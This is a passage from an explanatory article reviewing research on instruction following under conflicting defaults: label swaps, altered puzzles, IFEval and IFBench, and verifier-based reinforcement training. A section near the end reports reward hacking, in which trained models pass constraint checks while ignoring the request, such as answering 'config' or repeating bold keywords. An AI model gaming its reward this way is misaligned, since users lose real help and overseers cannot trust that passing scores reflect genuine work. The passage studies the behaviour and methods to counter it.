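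Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, and PaLM fell as low as 31%. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about chance, so size alone was not enough to make a model follow the swapped labels.

Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, did not fall below chance at any size, apparently because instruction tuning had strengthened its reliance on the labels' usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on arbitrary labels restored much of the lost ability to follow swapped labels at all model sizes, even though that training included no such examples.

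Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, told models to swap labels, for example to output "negative" for a positive review. Model size had no consistent effect. Averaged over several kinds of swapped label, results improved with size for Vicuna and OpenAI's models, worsened for OPT-IML, and fell and then rose for Flan-T5. Larger models generally did better when the labels were neutral words such as "foo" and "bar".

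When the instruction swapped the datasets' own label names, ChatGPT and GPT-4 both averaged about 50%. This reflected large differences between tasks, not guessing. On one set of film reviews, GPT-4 carried out the swap almost perfectly, scoring only 5 points lower than with normal labels. On SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, both models ignored the swap almost completely, with GPT-4 losing 99 points and ChatGPT 96. Step-by-step reasoning helped greatly on tasks like SICK, but GPT-4's average was still 24 points below its score with normal labels. Li, Yan and colleagues suspect that the swap is harder when the task itself takes more reasoning.

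### What could reconcile the results

One conjecture is that greater size strengthens both the default and the effect of the instruction, at different rates. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers. Let $d$ be how strongly it favours the default, in log-odds, and $s$ how far the instruction pushes it the other way. The chance of following the instruction is then

$$P(\text{follow}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - d)}}.$$

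The values below are invented.

| Model | Default $d$ | Instruction $s$ | Chance of following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Large | 3 | 5 | 88% |

The small model has not learned the quotation and cannot infer what the user wants. The medium model has learned the quotation, but the instruction is still too weak to override it. In the large model, the quotation and the instruction both have stronger effects, and the model follows the instruction. Wei and colleagues propose a similar explanation, which they call speculative. They suggest that medium-sized models can perform an easier "distractor task", such as completing the quotation, but only larger models can ignore it.

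Each half of the idea has some support. Larger models memorise more, which should raise $d$ for famous quotations, and they handle neutral labels better, which suggests that $s$ rises too. But the formula can fit almost any curve if nobody measures $d$ separately. For Memo Trap, researchers could measure it by giving each model the start of the quotation without the instruction, as Rana did with banned words.

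The Qwen3.5 results would then show mainly the later part of the curve. Even the 0.8B model classified 82% to 93% of the sentiment examples correctly, so its default was already strong at the start of the comparison. The rise in failures from 0.8B to 2B on all three multiple-choice datasets could be the end of the earlier part. This is also conjecture. Parameter counts from 2022 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because training has changed so much.

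The kind of training may matter as much as size. Most models in the Inverse Scaling Prize had only been through pretraining, so an instruction was more text to continue. Qwen3.5 has had extensive post-training, which may have included more unusual requests than the early instruction tuning that made Flan-PaLM keep using ordinary labels. Testing this would require comparing models of the same sizes from one family before and after post-training.

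Neither conjecture explains the arithmetic results very well. Qwen2.5 72B was no better than the 7B version at adding one to an answer, even though both could reason first, so a lack of space to reason can't fully explain the MultiArith failures. Larger models may be more confident in the number they have calculated, or have a stronger tendency to stop once they have it. Letting Qwen3.5 write out its working on MultiArith would at least show whether the 27B model loses track of the doubling instruction or never starts to follow it.

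## Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

A prompt can also make the constraint a premise of the problem, whereas an instruction to double the answer leaves the problem unchanged. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Two cars start at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, one at 60 km/h and the other at 70 km/h. The gap closes at 130 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet, but a model that recites the usual solution will still add the speeds and answer 2.3 hours.

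OpenAI's o1 got the altered problem wrong both in Chinese, the language of the test, and in English. The English failure is weaker evidence because the paper's translation says the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars heading towards each other.

Yan and colleagues had 17 people collect simple problems, mostly from brain-teaser blogs and puzzle sets for children, and change each one so that it looked nearly the same but needed a different solution. They gave 158 pairs of text problems to 23 models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. On average, the models scored 52 percentage points lower on the altered versions. o1 solved 86% of the originals and 30% of the altered problems. Some of the failures may also come from a tendency to treat every question as solvable, since 32 of the problems have no solution.

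### How written reasoning loses the condition

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested whether models that reason at length notice changed conditions more reliably, using 164 altered problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 220 maths questions from AIME (an American school competition) and MATH500 (a standard test set). A second model removed versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical training checked the rest, leaving 84. The other 80 problems are classic puzzles altered to have trivial answers. In one, the solver must find the heavier coin among twelve identical coins. In another, the solver must measure 3 gallons of water and has a 3-gallon jug.

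Four of the models could run with thinking on or off, which gives the cleanest comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Puzzles: off | Puzzles: on | AIME: off | AIME: on | MATH500: off | MATH500: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68 | 37 | 43 | 30 | 47 | 31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65 | 38 | 43 | 21 | 54 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 36 | 32 |
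| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 66 | 52 | 46 | 50 | 48 |

Thinking didn't help any of the four, although it had raised Qwen3-235B's overall score on the inverted instructions of *Inverse IFEval*.

The maths scores may be unreliable, because three of the six altered maths problems that the paper prints with solutions are faulty. One solution includes x = −1, which makes the equation's denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of an expression that can equal 1/84. The third problem is to find the least value of a sum that has none, because one term must be greater than 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. A model that handled these problems correctly would lose marks. If thinking makes correct handling more likely, the faulty answers could explain part of the loss in maths scores. They can't easily explain the 27 to 30 points that the Qwen models lost on the puzzles, where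 the right answers are much simpler.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model never registered the change. Jang and colleagues used an LLM to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response contained steps similar to the correct solution. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B passed this check 84% of the time without thinking and 96% with it. Of the responses that passed, 74% were correct without thinking and 38% with it. Similar steps are only weak evidence of understanding, but the result suggests that with thinking, the model usually registered the changed condition and then stopped applying it.

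The researchers describe three patterns in the written reasoning.

| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Interpretation overload | The model moves between several readings of the problem instead of accepting the plain one |
| Input distrust | The model decides that the prompt contains a typing error, a bad translation or some other mistake |
| Partial instruction attention | The model works from only part of the prompt, usually the end or the most striking part |

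In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, the growing number of rabbit pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence. One altered version starts with a "permanently infertile" pair, so the population never grows. The reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual sequence. Another prompt included an explicit statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

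To measure the drift, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a response with two reference solutions. If the response has $p$ paragraphs $r_1, \dots, r_p$, the contamination ratio is the share that are closer to the original solution than to the altered one:

$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{sim}(r_i, \text{original}) > \text{sim}(r_i, \text{altered})\,\right].$$

Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 40%, but fell sharply above that. In wrong answers, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on, which looks like a gradual return to the familiar solution. However, a model that is going to give the familiar answer will write text that resembles the familiar solution whatever the reason, so the ratio describes the failure but doesn't show what caused it.

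Making Qwen3-32B stop reasoning and answer after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 51% but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%.

Splitting a model's reasoning into single steps could show where a condition disappears. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) did this in *PHANTOM RECALL* for five open models on altered puzzles. Roughly half the steps were sound, and between 25% and 35% reached a wrong conclusion. They distinguished steps that misstate a clue from steps that add an unsupported assumption or carry an earlier mistake forward. But the model that sorted the steps agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time, so the proportions are rough.

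### Base 9 and absurd soccer

A prompt can also change the rules of a whole activity. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, an early study of such changes, includes arithmetic in base 9. In base 10, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so the last digit is 2 and 1 carries over. The next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 82. A model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic writes 81.

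*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found that models did substantially worse under altered rules than under the usual ones, with or without step-by-step reasoning, though mostly better than chance. It also checked comprehension with a simpler question about the altered rule. For base 9, this might be which number follows 18 (20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't fully explain its worse performance. The model may still have lacked practice, since training text contains far less arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10.

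In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) chose a task so easy that practice should matter little. Two teams take five shots each, a short commentary lists the hits and misses, and the model must name the winner. The researchers changed the rules but kept the counting the same. They tested 14 models, most of them older, on 100 matches per set of rules. They grouped models by price if those models had no special reasoning training.

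| Rule | Cheap models | Expensive models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hit earns a point and the highest score wins | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| A hit earns an ice cream | 98.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Teams shoot a net at a ball | 98.4% | 93.3% | 100% |
| The lowest score wins | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| A miss earns a point | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |
| A miss earns a point, and teams shoot a net at a ball | 96.4% | 83.1% | 100% |

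The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, made no mistakes. Among the others, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also perfect, while Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% under the ordinary rules to 48% when misses earned points.

The models did no worse under the ice cream rule, which is odd but doesn't change the winner, so oddness alone wasn't the problem. Rewarding misses and letting the lowest score win both reverse the usual result, and the two rules always produce the same winner, because the team with the most misses has the fewest hits. Yet the models did worse when misses earned points than when the lowest score won. Perhaps rewarding misses is harder because it goes against the usual meaning of a miss at every line of the commentary, while the lowest-score rule changes only the final comparison.

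Albright and colleagues are cautious about attributing the errors to learned habits. In a separate test, wrong answers tended to come with less confidence, and the researchers point out that they could be chance errors. The answers could show which explanation is right. A model that always applied the ordinary rules would be right only when the match was a draw, which happens in $\binom{10}{5}/2^{10}$ of matches, or about 25%. Its wrong answers would all name the ordinary winner, whereas chance errors would be more mixed.

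Average accuracy was lower under every rule, including the ordinary one, when prompts included three solved examples. But the researchers drew those prompts from the half that models had found hardest, so the examples may not have caused the drop.

### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

People often mistype questions, and a user who writes that two cars drive apart and then asks when they meet may well have meant "towards each other". A model that gives the answer to the familiar puzzle may therefore be making a sensible guess about what the user wanted. If so, telling the model that the wording is intended should remove most of the errors.

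Yan and colleagues added a sentence guaranteeing that the problem was correct and telling the model to follow its literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Original, confirmed | Altered | Altered, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 79% | 27% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82% | 44% | 21% | 32% |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86% | 87% | 19% | 17% |

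Across all the models, the confirmation raised scores on the altered problems by about 5 points, a small part of the original 52-point gap. It also made some models too literal. When asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

Jang and colleagues tried a similar control on Qwen3-32B, using three versions of a hint that the problem had no typing errors. The best version raised accuracy from 30% to 43% on the altered AIME problems and from 31% to 41% on the altered MATH500 problems. With the same hint, the model solved 76% of the original AIME problems and 86% of the original MATH500 problems.

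This control can underestimate the role of suspected typos, because it works only if the model accepts the confirmation. The model that treated the Tower of Hanoi statement as a typo could disregard the confirmation too. Even when a typo is a reasonable guess, a model can state its assumption and also answer the literal question, so that the user can see what it changed.

### Recall or difficulty?

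The model may also fail the altered problem because the problem is hard for it. Success on the original doesn't rule this out, since a model may solve a difficult original by recalling the answer and still be unable to solve even an easy variant. A better test is a problem that has the same logic as the altered one but doesn't resemble a well-known puzzle.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made problems of this kind for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. One of their puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons became one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, and so would the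 difference between them. But the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of 3, so none can reach 0, and the answer is no.

The trivial version changes 13 to 15. The 15 purple chameleons can now pair off with the 15 yellow ones, and all of them turn maroon. The reworded version replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, they switch to the third team.

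For 64 puzzles, Malek and colleagues compared all three versions. These are the results for seven of the nine models.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| OpenAI o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| OpenAI o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
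| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher on the reworded problems than on the ones that resembled a famous puzzle. The logic was the same, so difficulty can't explain that difference. Difficulty may explain some of the remaining errors, because o1 still missed 41% of problems that the researchers considered obvious. Models may also have recognised a few of the famous puzzles despite the new wording. Thinking seems to cause additional errors, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 22 points lower than the ordinary version even on the reworded problems.

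The solutions also contain signs of recall. On the full set of 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave 39 wrong answers. Human readers found material from the original puzzle in 32 of them, including 22 that repeated nearly the whole original solution. A solution with a correct answer can also rely on recall. For the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the famous argument about multiples of 3, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the answer was yes without showing how the chameleons could get there.

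*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without extended thinking. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Across 30 such pairs, nine models averaged 84.9% accuracy on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the errors on altered versions, the model answered as if there were a trick.

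People showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the original riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the participants had no memorised solution to resist. The fairest comparison would be with people who know the famous answer.

To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Difficulty alone doesn't explain this reversal, but it would make sense if models treated the change as a typing error, because a model that has memorised a riddle well has more reason to infer that the user meant the famous version. The study didn't test adding a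 sentence to confirm that the change was intentional.

Two other recent papers report similar failures but do not establish the cause. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models recommended switching doors in a version of the Monty Hall game-show puzzle altered so that switching, normally the right choice, was wrong. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) used modified puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and found answers that contradicted the text in the prompt. The models could have memorised the published solutions or relied on patterns from better-known languages. The paper suggests new puzzles in extinct languages as one way to distinguish these explanations.

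The main studies cover different parts of the problem.

| Study | Matched unaltered item | Confirmation that the change is intended | Equally unfamiliar problem with no famous twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jang and colleagues | Yes, for one model | Yes, for one model | No |
| Malek and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, for 64 puzzles |
| Fascendini and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
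| Albright and colleagues | Yes | Partly, since every prompt calls the game "absurd soccer" | Partly, through odd rules that keep the usual winner |

The missing experiment would add the confirming sentence to both the trivial and the reworded puzzles of Malek and colleagues. This would show whether resemblance to a famous puzzle still lowers accuracy when the model is told that the wording is correct.

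## Constraints a program can check: IFEval, IFBench and training on them

A few lines of code can check whether a response obeys a ban on commas, whereas marking an answer to an altered puzzle takes a reference solution and often an LLM judge. Researchers have built benchmarks from constraints that code can check, and developers now use the same code to train models, so a high score may partly reflect training on similar constraints.

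The best-known of these benchmarks is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It uses 25 types of instruction that a program can check. Some set a length or a number of bullet points, some require a keyword, and others ban commas, capital letters or particular words. To build the 541 prompts, the researchers attached one to three instructions to requests such as "write an essay", used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the prompts by hand.

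### One prompt through its verifiers

One IFEval prompt asks whether Prada or Nike is the better brand for sneakers. The answer must be in English and entirely in capital letters, end with a postscript that starts with "P.S.", and contain the word "sneaker" at least ten times. A model might open with "Here is my verdict on each sneaker brand:" and write everything after it in capitals, with nine more uses of the word and a postscript.

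| Constraint | Full answer | First line removed |
|---|---|---|
| English, all capitals | Fails because of the opening line | Passes |
| Postscript starting with "P.S." | Passes | Passes |
| "Sneaker" at least ten times | Passes with ten | Fails with nine |

IFEval's strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. This answer meets only two of the three constraints, so the whole prompt counts as failed.

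Loose scoring allows for harmless additions, such as bold type or an opening like "Sure, here it is:". A program makes eight versions of the answer by removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line in every combination, including none. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it. In the example, all three constraints pass and so does the prompt, although no single version meets all three. Zhou and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in which an answer over the word limit can pass once the program has dropped a line. They therefore treat loose scores as a supplement to strict ones.

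None of the three verifiers checks whether the answer chooses a brand. A model could write "SNEAKER" ten times, add a short postscript and pass all three.

### From 77% to a solved test

In late 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions under strict scoring and met every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. Loose scoring added about two points to each figure. The small version of Google's PaLM 2 met every instruction in 43.1% of prompts.

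IFEval is now mostly of historical interest. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Developers have also trained models for this kind of test. NVIDIA, for example, created training data for Nemotron-4 by combining requests with constraints from IFEval's list.

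Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether the skill extended to other rules. It has 58 new types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question, ending every sentence with an emoji, or using only words whose length is a prime number. The constraints are attached to requests that real users had typed into a chatbot. These requests came from an unreleased part of the collection, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. After people removed prompts whose constraint didn't make sense with the request, 300 remained.

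Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the team worked, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. The drop alone doesn't show this, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be challenging. For example, using only words of prime length would be hard even for a model that had never been trained on a benchmark.

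One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's own types of constraint but changed the numbers. For example, if the test set a maximum of between 1 and 20 sentences, the training prompts set a maximum of between 20 and 40. This model did consistently worse on IFEval than one trained on the same numbers as the test. A model trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did as well or better. So a model can learn a rule partly as a set of familiar values, and a high score may not mean that it can follow even the same rule with a different number.

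### IFBench scores in 2026

IFBench has since become much easier for the best models. In a post from May 2026, Ai2 gives these scores, measured by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis:

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

The top score has hardly moved since. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. The company runs 294 questions five times each, so the 0.4-point lead equals about one question.

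Ai2's post claimed that IFBench, unlike most benchmarks, had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its general index of model ability "due to saturation", saying that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. This is surprising because the top score was 83% and the leading Claude models had scored below 59% a month earlier.

The Claude scores suggest another problem with using IFBench to measure general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index at the time. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis notes in the Ai2 post that IFBench scores cluster by developer. He thinks this is because most laboratories concentrate their post-training on coding and tool use, which rarely improves this kind of instruction following. If he is right, a high IFBench score may mainly indicate that the developer trained for such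 constraints.

### Training with the verifiers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of human ratings to score a model's answers during training. Pyatkin and colleagues applied it to constraints in four steps.

1. They took an ordinary request and added between one and six constraints, avoiding combinations that contradict each other.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to the prompt.
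3. The verifiers checked every answer, and each constraint it met added to its reward.
4. A training algorithm called GRPO compared the answers with one another and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely.

In its standard form, GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward $r_i$ is from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

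Suppose a prompt has three constraints, and four answers meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the scores are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first answer and lowers it for those in the last. Nobody has to write an example answer, but the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers meet the same number of constraints.

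The researchers trained a version of Tülu 3 8B on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, a set they call IFTrain. IFEval therefore measures performance on constraint types the model saw in training, and IFBench measures it on held-out types.

| Type of constraint | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **IFEval (familiar)** | **81.1%** | **92.2%** |
| Capital and small letters | 82.9% | 92.0% |
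| Format | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| Length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| **IFBench (held out)** | **25.5%** | **44.6%** |
| Counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

Scores rose by more points on the held-out constraint types, but they also started lower. Training eliminated about 59% of the failures on IFEval but about 26% on IFBench.

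The held-out constraints in IFBench also overlap slightly with those in IFTrain. One, which requires a given word at a given position in a given sentence, appears in the IFTrain list in almost the same words. A few others are close to IFTrain constraints. IFBench's request for ten palindromes, for example, resembles IFTrain's request for one. Most of the 58 types have no counterpart in IFTrain, so the gain is probably real, but it may overstate how well the training would carry over to completely different rules.

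Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three and no IFBench prompt more than two. Training on a wider variety of constraints also helped. When the researchers left out one category of constraint at a time, IFEval scores fell most without the length or keyword constraints and barely changed without those on capital letters or format.

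The researchers also compared GRPO with DPO, which learns from preference pairs, using the same prompts and verifiers. GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, so its clearest advantage was on the kinds of constraints used in training.

Starting from a base model and having it reason before answering gave better results on held-out constraints. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3 8B, reached 54.1% on IFBench this way. But the starting model and the use of reasoning both changed, so it isn't clear which one helped.

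### Passing the check without answering

Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge rates answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training. Scores on maths and general knowledge fell by only one to two points. In one example, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires the answer to contain certain keywords, be at least 972 words long and highlight six passages. The trained model ignored the question and repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

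Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied it in five model configurations of up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the user's request. Training on verifiers alone raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered the average quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96.

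In one example, the task was to explain a piece of Python code without using any word more than five times. The original model explained the code in three sentences and met the constraint. The trained model's whole answer was "config". A verifier would pass both answers, but the judge gave the first a 7 and the second a 1.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since an answer made only of words with prime lengths will read badly. But that doesn't explain the whole decline, because quality still fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints both before and after training. The judge may also score longer answers higher, and training cut the smallest model's average answer from 485 tokens to 152. But examples like "config" suggest that many of the shorter answers really were worse.

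Large commercial models can show the same behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a good explanation, which three LLM judges scored 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and its score fell to 2. Among the leading models Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers. A low IFBench score may therefore mean that a model gives more weight to the user's request, or just that it is worse at following constraints.

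The training didn't help much with broader instructions either. On three benchmarks that also cover meaning and usefulness, the trained models beat the original models in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *LIFT* that training on IFTrain barely improved performance on their benchmark, where models draft whole documents with required content.

### Rewarding the answer as well

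Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking by using a separate model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to score every answer that met at least one constraint. An answer gained 1 point of reward if its score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifiers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
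| Verifiers and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The researchers describe the combined version as slightly worse at instruction following. That is fair for IFEval but understates the drop on IFBench, where the gain shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The two runs may have differed in other ways, since the combined one stopped after 1,100 steps.

Yoon and colleagues looked for the missing part of the reward with Bayes' rule, the same tool that McCoy and colleagues used to explain mistakes with ciphers. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the answer, then

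$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The first factor measures whether the answer meets the constraints, which is what the verifiers check. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which is the model's default. In the cipher tasks, the default only hindered the model. With an open request, it also helps keep the answer relevant. For example, "Config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who only wants to understand some code.

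But rewarding probable answers directly made the smallest model repeat itself, because repetition is highly predictable. Its answers grew to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Yoon and colleagues therefore limit which probabilities are rewarded. Before training, they have the model answer each prompt once with the constraints and once without, and measure each answer's per-token probability given the request alone. During training, a new answer that meets at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its probability lies between these two values. If it is less probable than both, it gets only the ordinary reward for meeting constraints. If it is more probable than the unconstrained answer, it gets no reward at all.

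This method, CALIF, kept quality at 4.59 and raised the IFBench score to 34.6%, a gain slightly less than half of that from verifiers alone. The combined reward that Pyatkin and colleagues used to protect quality also lost much of the gain. So some of the improvement from verifiers alone seems to have come from answers that neglected the request.

### Verifiers and LLM judges

A verifier always gives the same result for the same text and takes very little compute, so it can check the huge number of responses that training requires. But it checks only the surface of the text. Zhou and colleagues give "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction that no simple program can settle. The search for "nut" misses marzipan for the same reason.

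A verifier can also make mistakes when checking the wording of an answer. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", an exact search fails an answer that puts the sentence in bold, because of the added asterisks. Another IFEval prompt asks for a riddle about a key that never uses the word "key". A program that only looked for those letters would reject a riddle containing the word "monkey".

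An LLM judge can take meaning into account, but its error rate has to be measured against human judgments. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) does this for 842 instructions, using F1 scores. For violations, F1 combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge reports, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | F1 for violated constraints | F1 for followed constraints |
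|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.909 |
| Human | 0.744 | 0.923 |

The two scores together imply that Gemini was wrong about roughly 14% of the constraints and the human judges about 12%. The model was nearly as reliable as a person, but that isn't a very high standard, since people often disagree about whether a text meets a constraint. The scores for violations are lower partly because only about a quarter of the constraints were violated, which means the same number of mistakes has a larger effect on that score.

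*SEQUOR* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. All four candidate judges were better at detecting a violation than at confirming that an answer complied. But the answers in that test came from models that had been told either to satisfy a constraint or to break it. Deliberate violations are probably more obvious than the accidental ones a judge has to find in practice.

A judge's accuracy also depends on its setup, as *Inverse IFEval* found when tuning its judge. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests whether a judge's verdict on a single constraint stays the same when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

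A judge's errors do more harm in training than in testing. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of answers makes a benchmark score somewhat inaccurate, but a model trained with that judge can learn to produce more of the answers it wrongly passes. Some developers accept this risk to train on constraints that programs can't check. *VerIF* (2025), for example, used the reasoning model QwQ-32B as a verifier during training.

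Goldstein and colleagues combine program checks with an LLM judge. In one task, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, a program checks that one section contains the word "tournament" at least three times, and the judge checks that the section explains how the championships began. An answer consisting only of the keyword would get very little reward. They report much less reward hacking with this training set than with IFTrain. Their judge scored an F1 of 0.73 against human annotations, so the reward still contains many errors.

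### Constraints without a measured default

IFEval and IFBench measure how often models meet a constraint, but not how often they would have met it without the instruction. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The sample answer has about a dozen words, and almost any model would stay within the limit by default.

Other IFEval prompts seem to ban a word the model would likely use. One asks for a post about a flea market without the word "flea". Another asks for a sentence containing "smart" to be translated into German without *schlau*, a common German equivalent. These resemble the bans that Rana studied. But Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how likely the words were without the ban, so we can't compare failures with the strength of the habit.

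Most IFBench constraints are unusual rather than contrary to a model's learned defaults. A model would almost never write a paragraph in which every word has a prime number of letters unprompted, but no particular habit conflicts with doing so. It is more likely to fail by miscounting the letters. Zhang and colleagues noted in *Inverse IFEval* that no earlier benchmark had focused on instructions that reverse what a model was trained to do, but they didn't measure the defaults either.

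As with the recipes, the results don't show how often answers would pass if the request left out the constraint. Here that would be easy to measure, because the same verifier could check both sets of answers. If 90% of answers passed with the constraint and 88% without it, the constraint had little effect. If the figures were 60% and 2%, it changed most of the answers, even though the score was lower. Yoon and colleagues already had leading models answer IFBench requests without the constraints, to compare quality, so they would only need to run the verifiers on those answers.

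## Many constraints at once

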